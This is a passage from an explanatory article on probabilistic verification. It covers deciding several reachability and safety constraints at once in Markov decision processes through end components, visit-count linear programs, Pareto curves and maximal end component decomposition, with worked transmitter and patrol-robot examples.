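# Satisfying several probabilistic constraints at once in a Markov decision process: end components, linear programs, certificates and shields

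## Markov decision processes, schedulers and end components

A Markov decision process (MDP) models a system that a controller can only partly steer. At each step the controller picks an action, which leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. Etessami, in *Analysis of Probabilistic Processes and Automata Theory*, lists queueing theory, finance, computational biology and verification among the fields that rely on such models. Verification aims for a mathematical guarantee. An engineer writes down the MDP and a requirement, and a program works out whether some controller meets the requirement and, if so, finds one.

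Requirements on a controller often conflict. Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz (2024), in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, give a typical pair, where the controller must reach its goal in at least 90% of runs and hit an error in at most 20%. The two percentages can add up to more than 100% because a run can hit an error, recover and then reach the goal. Suppose that a hasty controller reaches the goal in 95% of runs and hits an error in 30%, while a cautious one reaches the goal in 60% and hits an error in 5%. Each meets only one of the requirements. Choosing between them at random before each run does not help, because we would have to choose the hasty controller with probability at least 6/7 to meet the goal requirement and at most 3/5 to meet the error requirement. A third controller might still meet both by being hasty in some states and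 cautious in others. Testing controllers one by one will not settle whether such a controller exists, because there are infinitely many to test.

### The model and its schedulers

An MDP has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and a transition function P, where P(s, a, t) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state t. Not every action is available in every state, but each state has at least one available action, and for each available action the probabilities of the next states sum to 1. A run is an infinite sequence of states and actions that begins in a given initial state. Infinite runs can also represent tasks that finish, by treating the finished task as an absorbing state, which every action leads back to.

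A scheduler, also called a strategy or policy, picks actions by mapping each finite history to a probability distribution over the actions available at that point. It is memoryless if the distribution depends only on the current state, and deterministic if it always puts probability 1 on a single action, and neither property implies the other.

Under a given scheduler no choice remains, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain, a process in which probabilities alone determine the next state. For a memoryless scheduler σ the chain has the same states as the MDP, and it moves from s to t with probability

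Σₐ σ(s)(a) · P(s, a, t),

where σ(s)(a) is the probability that σ picks a in s. The chances of reaching a target then follow from linear equations. In one of Etessami's examples, a chain of six states, the chances x₁ and x₂ of reaching a certain state from the first two satisfy x₁ = x₂/3 + 1/2 and x₂ = 2x₁/5 + 1/5, which gives x₁ = 17/26. A scheduler that uses the history induces a Markov chain as well, but the states of that chain are the histories themselves, and there are infinitely many of those.

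A reachability constraint bounds the probability of ever entering a given set of states. A safety constraint, or invariant, bounds the probability of staying in a given set forever. A run stays in a set G forever exactly when it never enters a state outside G, so the probability of staying in G forever and the probability of ever entering a state outside G sum to 1. "Hit an error with probability at most 0.2" therefore means the same as "stay free of errors forever with probability at least 0.8", and one can rewrite any list of such constraints using only lower bounds. The two kinds still differ after this rewriting, because a run that reaches its target does so after finitely many steps, whereas no finite number of steps completes the task of staying safe forever.

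### Several constraints, one scheduler

A multi-objective query is the question whether one scheduler meets all of several such constraints. Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate it with an MDP that involves a single decision. From the start state the controller takes one of three actions, and there are two separate targets:

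| Action | Chance of reaching target 1 | Chance of reaching target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.6 | 0 |
| a₂ | 0 | 0.8 |
| a₃ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Some scheduler reaches target 1 with probability 0.6, and another reaches target 2 with probability 0.8. No single scheduler does both, because the targets exclude each other here and their probabilities under any one scheduler sum to at most 1. Separate checks of the two constraints would both succeed, but they wouldn't show whether one scheduler can satisfy both, since each check can use a different scheduler.

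A vector of required probabilities is achievable if a single scheduler meets or exceeds every entry. Randomising between actions adds vectors that no single action yields. For example, choosing a₁ or a₃ with probability 1/2 each gives 0.55 for target 1 and 0.25 for target 2. The Pareto curve consists of the achievable vectors in which raising any entry means lowering another. In this example it is a bent line from (0.6, 0) through (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 0.8), and the bend shows a designer where the trade-off becomes less favourable. Moving from a₁ to a₃ gives up 0.1 on target 1 and gains 0.5 on target 2. Continuing from a₃ to the end of the line gives up another 0.5 on target 1 and gains only 0.3 on target 2.

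The number of corners can grow faster than any polynomial in the number of states. Etessami and colleagues construct MDPs with n states and two targets whose Pareto curve has at least n^(c·log n) corners for some constant c > 0. Listing the curve exactly can therefore take more than polynomial time. An approximate curve can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the model and in 1/ε. It is a list of vectors such that, for each achievable vector, some listed vector comes within a factor 1 + ε of it.

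Several constraints can also force a more complicated scheduler. For a single reachability constraint, a memoryless scheduler is always enough. Etessami and colleagues describe a small MDP in which the run reaches a state labelled P₁, where action a leads back to P₁ and action b leads permanently to a part of the model where the label P₂ recurs for ever. The two constraints are that P₁ recurs for ever with positive probability and that P₂ does too. Either constraint alone can be met with probability 1. A deterministic scheduler either plays b at some visit or never plays it, so it meets only one of them. A memoryless scheduler that plays b with probability 0.1 at every visit will eventually play it with probability 1, and P₁ then stops recurring. A scheduler can meet both constraints by randomising at the first visit only and, if the outcome is a, playing a from then on, which requires both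 randomness and memory.

Sometimes a requirement has to hold under every scheduler, for instance when the scheduler represents an unpredictable environment. All schedulers satisfy a condition exactly when no scheduler violates it, so such a query is the negation of a query about whether some scheduler exists that violates the condition. Negation turns "and" into "or". The claim "every scheduler reaches the goal with probability at least 0.9 and hits an error with probability at most 0.2" is therefore false exactly when some scheduler breaks the first bound or some scheduler breaks the second, and two single-constraint checks are enough to decide it.

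The universal queries that need multi-objective methods contain an "or" or an "if". Etessami and colleagues use them to verify a large system one component at a time, through guarantees of the form "if the inputs satisfy one property with probability at least r₁, then the outputs satisfy another with probability at least r₂". A verifier checks such a guarantee by looking for a scheduler under which the first probability is at least r₁ and the second is below r₂. The guarantee holds if no such scheduler exists.

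### End components

Safety constraints concern the infinite future, so verifying them requires finding where a run can remain for ever. For example, a radio transmitter might have three states, *ready*, *waiting* and *off*. In *ready*, the action *send* always leads to *waiting*. In *waiting*, the action *listen* leads back to *ready* with probability 0.5, when an acknowledgement arrives, and otherwise leaves the transmitter in *waiting*. The action *switch off* leads from *waiting* to *off*, which is absorbing. A scheduler that uses only *send* and *listen* keeps the transmitter in a loop between *ready* and *waiting* for ever, so the pairs (*ready*, *send*) and (*waiting*, *listen*) make up an end component.

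An end component is a non-empty set of state-action pairs in which a scheduler can stay forever and reach every state from every other. Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger (2012), in *Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Reachability and Safety Games*, split this into two conditions. The set must be closed, meaning that every state its actions lead to with positive probability is also in the set, and recurrent, meaning that its actions connect each of its states to every other. The loop is still an end component when *switch off* is available, because a scheduler can choose not to use it.

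Now suppose the transmitter can fail, so that *listen* leads to *ready* with probability 0.5, to *waiting* with probability 0.49, and to an absorbing state *burnt out* with probability 0.01. The two working states still have arrows to each other, but they no longer form an end component with these actions, because *listen* can lead out of them. A scheduler can prevent this only by avoiding *listen*. The transmitter survives 100 uses of *listen* with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 0.37, and 1,000 uses with probability about 0.00004. If a scheduler keeps using *listen* for as long as the transmitter works, the transmitter burns out with probability 1.

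Suppose *ready* has another action, *pause*, which leaves the transmitter in *ready*. The pair (*ready*, *pause*) is an end component by itself. In the fault-free transmitter, it is part of a larger end component that also contains *send* and *listen*. A maximal end component (MEC) is an end component contained in no larger one. If two end components share a state, their union is also an end component, so no state lies in two MECs. An MDP with n states therefore has at most n MECs, although the number of end components can grow exponentially. The fault-free transmitter's two MECs are the working loop with *pause* and the state *off* with its one action. Verifiers compute the MECs from the graph of the model. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) improves on earlier certificates that let a separate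 program check that a list of MECs is correct.

### Where every run ends up

As Etessami notes, a run of a finite Markov chain enters, with probability 1, a strongly connected set of states that it cannot leave. This covers MDPs under memoryless schedulers, but not under schedulers that use the history. In the chain induced by such a scheduler, the states are histories, which only grow, so the chain never returns to a state and has no such set. However, under every scheduler, whatever its memory, the states and actions that a run uses infinitely often form an end component with probability 1.

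For the proof, let D be the set of state-action pairs that a run uses infinitely often. Because the MDP is finite, D is not empty and the run eventually uses only pairs in D. From then on it keeps travelling from each state of D to every other, so D is recurrent. Suppose D is not closed. Then some pair (s, a) in D leads with probability p > 0 to a state t outside D. The run uses (s, a) infinitely often but, from some moment on, never lands in t. Each use misses t with probability 1 − p regardless of what came before, so n uses in a row all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which tends to 0. An infinite streak of misses starting at a given moment therefore has probability 0. The streak can start at only countably many moments, so the set of all such runs also has probability 0.

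Conversely, a scheduler that picks uniformly among the actions of an end component never leaves it and, with probability 1, visits each of its states infinitely often.

With probability 1, a run that stays in G for ever settles in an end component whose states all lie in G, and once a run is in such a component a scheduler can keep it there with certainty. A safety constraint therefore reduces to a constraint on reaching such a component in finite time without leaving G on the way. The faulty transmitter can keep working for ever only in (*ready*, *pause*), so a scheduler has to stop sending at some point to have any chance of lasting safety. Long pauses between messages only delay the burn-out. Each message ends with an acknowledgement rather than a burn-out with probability 0.5/0.51, or 50/51. Sending five messages and then pausing for ever keeps the transmitter safe with probability (50/51)⁵,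 about 0.906; a sixth message lowers that to about 0.888. Under a safety constraint of 0.9, a scheduler that sends a fixed number of messages therefore has to stop at five.

### Origins

In *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification* (1995), Courcoubetis and Yannakakis characterised the programs that can violate a specification with positive probability. Their characterisation uses a strongly connected set that has at least one edge and that no random transition leaves. They used the argument about repeated chances to escape to prove that the last condition is necessary. Luca de Alfaro named such sets "end components" in his 1997 doctoral thesis, *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Systems*.

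Research on several objectives at once began with weighted sums. In *Markov Decision Processes and Regular Events*, the journal version of their 1990 conference paper, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis (1998) showed how to maximise a weighted sum of the probabilities of several properties. In the three-action example, equal weights select a₃, a corner of the Pareto curve. A designer cannot tell from one such optimum whether a particular pair of demands is achievable. Etessami and colleagues posed that question for general properties of runs at a conference in 2007, and gave an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the MDP. Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger had already treated several rewards together, but with discounting, which makes later steps count less and keeps every total finite. Without discounting, a run that remains in an end component can use the same action infinitely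 often, so the expected number of uses may be infinite. Etessami and colleagues had to exclude that case before using these expected numbers as variables in a linear program.

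## Two targets and three actions: deciding by linear programming

The MDP with three actions is small enough to solve by hand, and the same reasoning extends to large MDPs. From the start state s, action a₁ reaches the two targets with probabilities (0.6, 0), a₂ with (0, 0.8) and a₃ with (0.5, 0.5). An even mix of a₁ and a₃ gives (0.55, 0.25). Suppose a designer demands (0.4, 0.65). Trying mixtures one by one finds none that meets this demand, but a failed search does not prove that no scheduler can meet it.

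A weighted score proves that no scheduler meets the demand. A scheduler's score is 0.6 times its probability of reaching target 1 plus its probability of reaching target 2. Action a₁ scores 0.36, a₂ scores 0.8, and a₃ scores 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. Randomising between the actions gives a weighted average of these scores, so no scheduler scores above 0.8. A scheduler that met the demand would score at least 0.24 + 0.65 = 0.89.

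The weights (0.6, 1) come from the edge of the Pareto curve between a₂ and a₃, where every vector scores exactly 0.8. Equal weights would also rule out (0.4, 0.65), whose entries sum to more than 1, but not (0.4, 0.58), whose entries sum to 0.98. With weights (0.6, 1), the second demand scores 0.82, which exceeds 0.8, so it is impossible too. If target 1 must be reached with probability at least 0.4, the highest probability any scheduler can achieve for target 2 is 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.56. Choosing a₃ with probability 0.8 and a₂ with probability 0.2 attains it.

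### The linear program

In a larger model the controller makes many choices in sequence. The probability of reaching a target involves products of the probabilities of those choices, which makes it awkward to search for a scheduler directly. Etessami and colleagues avoid these products by using expected visit counts as the unknowns. The demands then become linear inequalities, and linear programming can decide whether they can all be met. Linear programming finds numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities, often while maximizing a linear expression.

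Let F₁, …, Fₖ be the target sets, one for each demand r₁, …, rₖ. The sets may overlap, and every state in them is absorbing. Let α(s) be the probability that a run starts in s, which is 1 for a single initial state and 0 elsewhere. The program has a variable y(s, a) for each non-target state s and available action a, and a variable y(t) for each target state t. All variables are at least 0, and they satisfy

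Σₐ y(s, a) − Σ₍ᵤ,ᵦ₎ y(u, b) · P(u, b, s) = α(s) for each non-target state s,

y(t) = Σ₍ᵤ,ᵦ₎ y(u, b) · P(u, b, t) for each target state t,

where (u, b) ranges over the non-target states and their actions. For each i, the sum of y(t) over the states t in Fᵢ must be at least rᵢ.

The equations describe a flow of probability through the model. One unit enters at the start. At each non-target state, the outflow through the actions equals the inflow plus the probability of starting there. The flow stops at the targets, and the amount that collects at each one is the probability of reaching it.

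For the three-action model, write y₁, y₂ and y₃ for the counts of the three actions. Nothing flows back into s, so the program reduces to

y₁ + y₂ + y₃ = 1, 0.6y₁ + 0.5y₃ ≥ r₁, 0.8y₂ + 0.5y₃ ≥ r₂.

A run uses exactly one of the three actions, so the counts are the probabilities of choosing each one. The demand (0.55, 0.25) has the solution (½, 0, ½), and the demand (0.4, 0.65) has none.

Counts and probabilities come apart once a run can return to a state. Add a fourth action a₄, which leads back to s with probability 0.5, to target 1 with probability 0.2 and to target 2 with probability 0.3. A scheduler that always picks a₄ uses it twice on average, because half of all attempts lead to another one. Its count is therefore 2, and the flows into the targets are 2 · 0.2 = 0.4 and 2 · 0.3 = 0.6. The balance at s becomes

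y₁ + y₂ + y₃ + y₄ − 0.5y₄ = 1.

One solution is y₂ = 0.5 and y₄ = 1, with y₁ = y₃ = 0. The flow into target 1 is 0.2, and the flow into target 2 is 0.8 · 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.7. To turn the solution into a scheduler, divide each count by the total for its state:

σ(s)(a) = y(s, a) / Σᵦ y(s, b).

The total at s is 1.5, so the scheduler picks a₄ with probability 2/3 and a₂ with probability 1/3 at every visit. A direct calculation agrees. The probability x of reaching target 1 satisfies x = (2/3)(0.2 + 0.5x), which gives x = 0.2, and the corresponding equation for target 2 gives 0.7.

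A scheduler that remembers the result of a coin toss achieves the same vector. It tosses a fair coin once before the run, then always plays a₄ on heads and always plays a₂ on tails. The result is the average of (0.4, 0.6) and (0, 0.8), which is (0.2, 0.7). The average counts are ½ · 2 = 1 for a₄ and ½ · 1 = 0.5 for a₂, the same as in the solution above. The memoryless scheduler picks a₄ with a higher probability than the coin does because the run can return to s after a₄, and the scheduler then chooses again.

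A strict lower bound needs one more variable. To decide whether a scheduler can reach target 2 with probability *more* than 0.56 and target 1 with probability at least 0.4, Etessami and colleagues would require the flow into target 2 to be at least 0.56 + z and maximise z. Such a scheduler exists exactly when the largest z is positive. In the original three-action model the largest z is 0, so 0.56 is the highest probability attainable for target 2 under the constraint on target 1.

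### Keeping the counts finite

The linear program is useful only if its solutions match what schedulers can achieve. Etessami and colleagues first remove some states from the model, then prove that the match holds in both directions.

When a₁ misses target 1, which happens with probability 0.4, the run ends in an absorbing state from which it can reach neither target. A run that enters this dead state repeats its only action forever, so the expected count of that action is infinite. If the linear program included the state, with count y_d, its outflow would be y_d and its inflow would be y_d + 0.4y₁ + 0.2y₂, since a₂ can miss too. Setting them equal would force y₁ = y₂ = 0 and wrongly leave only a₃ available. A verifier therefore searches the graph for all such states and deletes them, and the probability of entering them drops out of the flow.

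Deleting them does not yet guarantee finite counts. If s also had an action *wait* that always leads back to s, a scheduler could wait forever even though it could reach a target. Etessami and colleagues rule this out by changing the scheduler wherever it would never reach any target from then on. They replace the rest of its plan with one that reaches some target with positive probability. This cannot lower the probability of reaching any target, so a scheduler that met the demands still meets them. A memoryless scheduler also stays memoryless.

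After the change, a memoryless scheduler has a positive chance of reaching a target from every state. Let n be the number of remaining non-target states. A shortest path to a target takes at most n steps, so there is some q > 0 such that, from any state, the run reaches a target within n steps with probability at least q. The probability that the run is still among non-target states after m · n steps is then at most (1 − q)ᵐ. Summing these bounds over successive blocks of n steps gives an expected length of at most n/q before the run reaches a target or drops out, so no expected visit count exceeds n/q.

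When the expected counts are finite, the equations hold because the expected number of times a run leaves s equals the expected number of times it enters s plus the probability that it starts there. A run can enter an absorbing target from outside at most once, so the expected number of such entries is the probability that one occurs. Every memoryless scheduler that meets the demands therefore yields a solution of the program.

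The argument depends on the demands being lower bounds. Baier and colleagues write the program in matrix form and, for lower bounds, replace the balance equation with an inequality, so that outflow minus inflow is at most the starting probability. Losing flow can only make a lower bound harder to meet, so the weaker condition admits no false solutions. For upper bounds, they reverse the inequality and require the model to have no end components outside the targets. They need this requirement because a scheduler that waits forever reaches each target with probability 0, and so satisfies every upper bound, but no finite flow in the program represents it.

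### From a solution back to a scheduler

The other direction starts with any solution y of the program and the scheduler σ that, in each state, chooses actions in proportion to their counts in y. σ can choose any action in a state with no outflow because it never reaches one. This is because a state s where a run can start has outflow at least α(s) > 0, and any flow that enters a state must leave it.

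It remains to show that σ reproduces the counts it came from. Let z(s) be the total outflow of s in the solution. Since y(s, a) = z(s) · σ(s)(a), the balance equation turns into

z(s) = α(s) + Σᵤ z(u) · P^σ(u, s),

where P^σ(u, s) is the probability that σ moves from u to s in one step. The expected number of visits to s under σ obeys the same equation. Could the equation have two different solutions? Their difference d would satisfy d = d · P^σ, and hence d = d · (P^σ)ᵐ for every m. As long as every state leads on to a target, (P^σ)ᵐ tends to 0 as m grows, so d is 0. The totals z(s) are therefore the true visit counts, and the flow into each target is the true probability of reaching it.

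The proviso needs care because a solution can contain an idle loop. Suppose σ never enters a state u, which has an action *wait* that returns to u. Setting y(u, *wait*) = 5 adds 5 to both the outflow and the inflow of u, so the balance equation still holds, but this flow describes no run. Etessami and colleagues overlook this case in the proof sketch of their 2007 conference version, where they write that flow conservation makes every state with positive outflow reachable from the start and able to reach a target. Their full proof restricts the uniqueness argument to states from which flow reaches a target. No flow enters this group, since any state that sent flow in would itself belong to it. An idle loop sends no flow to the targets, so ignoring it doesn't change the probabilities of reaching them.

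### Why memory adds nothing here

The program describes only memoryless schedulers, but when the targets are absorbing, a memoryless scheduler can meet any demands that a scheduler with memory can. The program therefore never wrongly reports demands as impossible. The proof uses the same kind of weighted score that ruled out (0.4, 0.65).

Let M be the set of vectors that memoryless schedulers achieve, and U the set that arbitrary schedulers achieve. M is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its vectors. This holds because any weighted average of two solutions of the linear program is also a solution, and some memoryless scheduler realises it. The coin toss between a₄ and a₂ was an example.

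Suppose some vector r lies in U but not in M. Because M is closed and convex, a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) separates r from M. This means there are weights w₁, …, wₖ with which r scores strictly more than every vector in M. None of the weights has to be negative, because lowering an entry of an achievable vector leaves it achievable.

We turn the score into a reward by giving a run, whenever it first enters a target state, the sum of the weights of all target sets that contain that state. The expected reward of a scheduler is then w₁ times its probability of reaching F₁, plus w₂ times its probability of reaching F₂, and so on. Maximizing this reward is a single-objective problem, so classical MDP theory guarantees that some memoryless deterministic scheduler attains the maximum among all schedulers. Its vector lies in M and scores at least as high as r, which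 contradicts the choice of r. Hence U and M are the same set.

The proof depends on the hyperplane because the classical theorem covers only a single number, not several demands together. Any gap between U and M would appear as a gap in some weighted sum, to which the theorem does apply. Randomisation is still necessary because, although deterministic schedulers attain the maximum of every weighted sum, vectors in the middle of an edge, such as (0.55, 0.25), require a mixture.

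The targets must also be absorbing. Suppose that *left* leads from s to target 1 and then back to s, while *right* leads to target 2 for good. A scheduler that plays *left* once and then *right* reaches both targets with probability 1. A memoryless scheduler that plays *left* with probability p at every visit to s reaches target 1 only if its first choice is *left*, which happens with probability p. It reaches target 2 with probability 1 if p is below 1, and never if p is 1. The reward argument fails because only the first visit to target 1 should give a reward, and s is the same state before and after that visit. Using a product MDP whose states include whether target 1 has been visited restores the argument but makes the model larger.

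### How many corners the trade-off has

The linear program decides one demand at a time. A designer who has not yet chosen the probability thresholds may prefer to see the whole Pareto curve. Each corner of the curve is the best vector for some choice of weights, so a deterministic memoryless scheduler attains it. There are finitely many such schedulers, so the curve has finitely many corners, though possibly very many.

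Etessami and colleagues derive the lower bound of n^(c·log n) corners from a known family of shortest-path graphs in which every edge has two weights, such as a travel time and a toll. The nodes form layers, and each edge leads from one layer to the next, so all routes from start to finish have the same number of edges. The trade-off between total time and total toll in these graphs already has that many corners.

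The translation from a graph to an MDP turns each edge into an action. The action moves to the next node with probability 1/2. With small probabilities it ends in one of the two targets, an absorbing red state and an absorbing blue state, and otherwise the run can no longer reach either target. The probability of red decreases linearly with the edge's travel time, and the probability of blue decreases linearly with its toll. Every route reaches layer i with probability 1/2ⁱ, so the red and blue probabilities include a factor of 2ⁱ to make early and late edges count equally. The total probability of ending in red is then a constant minus a fixed multiple of the route's total time, and the same holds for blue and the total toll. Faster routes therefore make red more likely, routes with lower tolls make blue more likely, and every corner of the trade-off between time and toll becomes a corner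 of the Pareto curve. The MDP has only two targets and no loops apart from absorbing states, so the difficulty arises even in simple models.

An approximation can be far shorter. For ε = 0.25 in the original three-action model, two vectors are enough: (0.5, 0.5), from a₃, and (0.25, 0.65), from an even mix of a₂ and a₃. Multiplying them by 1 + ε = 1.25 gives (0.625, 0.625) and (0.3125, 0.8125). Every achievable vector lies below one of these scaled vectors in both entries, so the two original vectors form an ε-approximate Pareto curve. This list rules out (0.4, 0.65), which lies below neither scaled vector. It leaves (0.4, 0.6) undecided, because that vector lies below (0.625, 0.625), although the exact score of 0.84 rules it out. A designer can use a coarse list to find the interesting region and then run the exact linear program on particular demands.

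Etessami and colleagues compute such a list by applying Papadimitriou and Yannakakis's 2000 result on linear programs with several objectives to the visit-count program. They also point out that the method only requires a routine that maximises weighted sums of the objectives, exactly or approximately. A verifier can therefore use fast iterative methods for single-objective MDPs instead of solving one large linear program.

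### Roots in operations research

Operations researchers used visit counts long before anyone applied them to verification. They wanted to find the policy with the highest reward in problems such as maintaining machines or managing stock. Lasserre's handbook chapter on the linear programming approach to MDPs traces it to De Ghellinck, d'Epenoux and Manne, who studied models with finitely many states and actions in the early 1960s.

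In 1976, Lodewijk Kallenberg was looking for a thesis subject. He and his adviser Arie Hordijk found one in Cyrus Derman's 1970 book on finite MDPs, as he recalls in *Derman's book as inspiration* (Kallenberg, 2012). Hordijk and Kallenberg (1979) then showed that a single linear program is enough to find a policy with the best long-run average reward, and analysed how the program's solutions relate to memoryless policies. Kallenberg published a revised version of his thesis as the monograph *Linear Programming and Finite Markovian Control Problems* (Kallenberg, 1983).

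Etessami and colleagues trace the visit-count program for reachability to the dual of the standard linear program for a single target. The standard program has one variable for each state, the highest probability of reaching the target from there, while the dual has one for each state-action pair. Operations researchers had also studied MDPs with several objectives, mostly with discounted or long-run average rewards, and research on constrained MDPs in reinforcement learning continues that work. According to Etessami and colleagues, none of the earlier work seemed to imply directly that one can decide in polynomial time whether some policy meets several undiscounted reachability demands at once. They had to add the treatment of infinite visit counts and the hyperplane argument.

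### Running time

The linear program is small relative to the model, with one variable for each state-action pair and one for each target state, one equation for each state, and one inequality for each demand. The time needed to solve it depends on how fast general linear programming algorithms run.

Khachiyan's ellipsoid method showed in 1979 that linear programs can be solved in polynomial time. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the bound depends not only on the number of variables and constraints but also on the number of bits needed to write down the data. Longer numbers make each arithmetic operation take more work and may also increase the number of operations. For an MDP, the bound on the number of operations therefore rises when an engineer replaces a failure probability of 0.01 with 0.0098713, even though the states and actions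 are the same.

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, whose number of arithmetic operations is bounded by a polynomial in the numbers of variables and constraints. Applied to the visit-count program, it decides a query in a number of operations that depends only on the numbers of states, actions and demands, and not on how many digits the transition probabilities and demands have. Each operation still takes longer on longer numbers. Queries could already be decided in polynomial time, so the algorithm improves the worst-case guarantee but does not put the problem in an easier complexity class. It also does not reduce the number of corners on an exact Pareto curve.

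OpenAI also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which matters for the simplex method, the oldest general method for linear programs. The textbook simplex method moves from corner to corner along the edges of the region of solutions. The disproof provides regions in which some corners are more than polynomially many edges apart, and Huiberts concludes that no textbook version can run in polynomial time on all linear programs. Huiberts sees little practical relevance, because the smallest such region has about 10^(10^19) dimensions and real solvers differ from the textbook method in many ways.

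The flow equations alone do not produce such distances in an MDP without end components outside its targets. The corners of the region they define correspond to deterministic memoryless schedulers, and changing the action in one state at a time can turn any such scheduler into any other. Each change moves along at most one edge, so with n states, any two corners are at most n edges apart. The inequalities for the demands cut through this region and can create new corners, to which this bound does not apply.

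Models with an opponent were harder. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) lists among the new results a polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information, in which two players with opposite aims replace the single controller.

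## A patrol robot that must deliver and must not crash: the end-component quotient

A scheduler can meet a safety constraint by avoiding every risky action forever. Visit counts represent such a scheduler badly, because an endless run makes some of them infinite. A constructed example of a robot with two locations shows this problem and how verifiers fix it. Its probabilities are chosen to keep the arithmetic short.

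The robot starts at its dock. The only action there is *go*, which leads to the patrol point. At the patrol point the robot can choose *back*, which returns it to the dock, or *deliver*, which succeeds with probability 0.8 and causes a crash with probability 0.2. Both outcomes end the run, so *delivered* and *crashed* are absorbing states. The designer wants the robot to deliver with probability at least 0.4 and to avoid ever crashing with probability at least 0.9.

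A scheduler can meet both demands by tossing a fair coin before the run. On heads, the robot moves back and forth between the dock and the patrol point forever, and on tails, it tries to deliver at the first opportunity. Overall, it delivers with probability ½ · 0.8 = 0.4 and crashes with probability ½ · 0.2 = 0.1.

If we delete *back*, the robot has to deliver as soon as it reaches the patrol point, so it crashes with probability 0.2 and no scheduler meets the safety demand. A correct method must return yes for the full model and no for the model without *back*.

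### Two linear programs that give wrong answers

Let g, b and d be the expected visit counts of *go*, *back* and *deliver*. The flow into *delivered* is 0.8d and the flow into *crashed* is 0.2d. The demands are therefore 0.8d ≥ 0.4 and 0.2d ≤ 0.1, so d = 0.5.

A strict program requires all flow to reach an outcome, so it balances the flow exactly at both locations:

g − b = 1 at the dock,

b + d − g = 0 at the patrol point.

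Adding the two equations gives d = 1, whatever the value of b. A delivery attempt is then certain, the crash probability is 0.2, and the program has no solution. A verifier that relied on it would wrongly answer no for the full model, because the equations cannot represent schedulers that may patrol for ever, whose expected counts for *go* and *back* are infinite.

A leaky program uses the weaker condition that is enough for lower bounds, so flow can vanish at any state:

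g − b ≤ 1 at the dock,

b + d − g ≤ 0 at the patrol point.

One solution is g = 1, b = 0 and d = 0.5. One unit of flow reaches the patrol point, half of it continues into *deliver*, and the other half disappears. The answer is right for the full model, where the missing half can represent patrolling forever. But the solution does not use *back*, so it remains a solution after we delete that action. The robot can then only deliver, so the missing half corresponds to no possible behaviour and the leaky program wrongly returns yes.

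Flow should be able to vanish exactly where a run can stop making progress. These places are the end components, since every run settles in one with probability 1 and a scheduler can stay in any of them forever. In the full model, (*dock*, *go*) and (*patrol point*, *back*) form an end component. Without *back*, the only end components are the two absorbing outcomes.

### Which demands need the repair

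The three-action model didn't need this care, and neither do larger models whose demands are all lower bounds on the probability of reaching absorbing targets. Suppose the robot's designer drops the safety demand and asks only for delivery with probability at least 0.4. The strict program gives d = 1 and a delivery probability of 0.8. The leaky program limits d to at most 1, so its maximum is also 0.8. Both answers are correct even though the model still contains the loop.

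Leaving out the endless patrols does no harm here because sending a patrolling robot to deliver instead can only raise the probability of delivery. Etessami and colleagues use the same replacement to keep visit counts finite, and it works for any number of lower bounds.

The exchange can break an upper bound, because it turns a patrolling robot, which never crashes, into one that crashes with probability 0.2. The robot example also shows why Baier and colleagues apply their program for upper bounds only to models without end components outside the targets. In this example, the program's reversed inequalities, g − b ≥ 1 and b + d − g ≥ 0, add up to d ≥ 1. The program then has no solution even if the only constraint is a crash probability of at most 0.1, which the robot could meet by never delivering.

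The difficulty remains if we rewrite the demand as a lower bound, "with probability at least 0.9, never crash". A run that never crashes either delivers successfully or patrols for ever. Successful deliveries end in the absorbing state *delivered*, but the model has no such state for endless patrols. No scheduler reaches *delivered* with probability above 0.8, so a lower bound of 0.9 on reaching it could not be met. The model needs an extra final state for endless patrols, and a verifier must find the end components before it can add such states correctly.

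### Finding the maximal end components

It is enough to find the MECs, since every end component lies inside one. The standard algorithm works on the graph of the model, which has an arrow from one state to another whenever some action can lead there. It repeats three steps:

1. Split the graph into strongly connected components, the largest sets of states in which every state has a path to every other.
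2. Delete every action that can lead out of the component containing its state.
3. If step 2 deleted anything, return to step 1 with the smaller graph. Otherwise stop; each component that still has an action is a MEC.

A strongly connected component is a weaker notion than a MEC. A strategy can keep the next state inside a strongly connected component with positive probability, but inside a MEC with probability 1 (Hartmanns, Kohlen and Lammich, 2025, *Efficient Formally Verified Maximal End Component Decomposition for MDPs*).

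The robot's graph has three strongly connected components. One contains the dock and the patrol point, and the other two are the single states *delivered* and *crashed*. The action *deliver* can lead out of its component, so the algorithm deletes that action. In the second round, *go* and *back* still connect the dock and the patrol point, and no remaining action leads out, so this loop is a MEC. The absorbing states *delivered* and *crashed* are each a MEC as well.

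One deletion can make another necessary. Suppose the dock has a second action, *detour*, which leads to a corridor. The corridor's only action, *cross*, returns to the dock with probability 0.9 and causes a crash with probability 0.1. The dock, the patrol point and the corridor now form one strongly connected component, and the first round deletes *deliver* and *cross*. Without *cross*, the corridor has no way back to the dock, so in the second round it is a component by itself. Because *detour* now leads out of the dock's component, the algorithm deletes it, and the third round finds the same loop as before.

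The deletions never remove any part of an end component. If an action in an end component can lead to a state t, then t is also in the end component, because end components are closed. They are also connected, so there is a path from t back to the action's state. Both states therefore lie in the same strongly connected component, and the algorithm keeps the action. When the algorithm stops, each component with actions is closed and connected, so it is an end component. It is also maximal, because any larger end component would have survived the deletions too.

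If the list of MECs omits the robot's loop, the verifier's answer changes from yes to no. If the list includes a loop that a random transition can leave, the verifier may report safety that no scheduler can achieve. Hartmanns and colleagues therefore wrote the first computer-checked correctness proof of a MEC algorithm, using the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. They refined the algorithm step by step into low-level code, proving each step correct, and built it into an existing model checker, mcsta. The verified code performed on par with the unverified code it replaced.

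### How fast the decomposition runs

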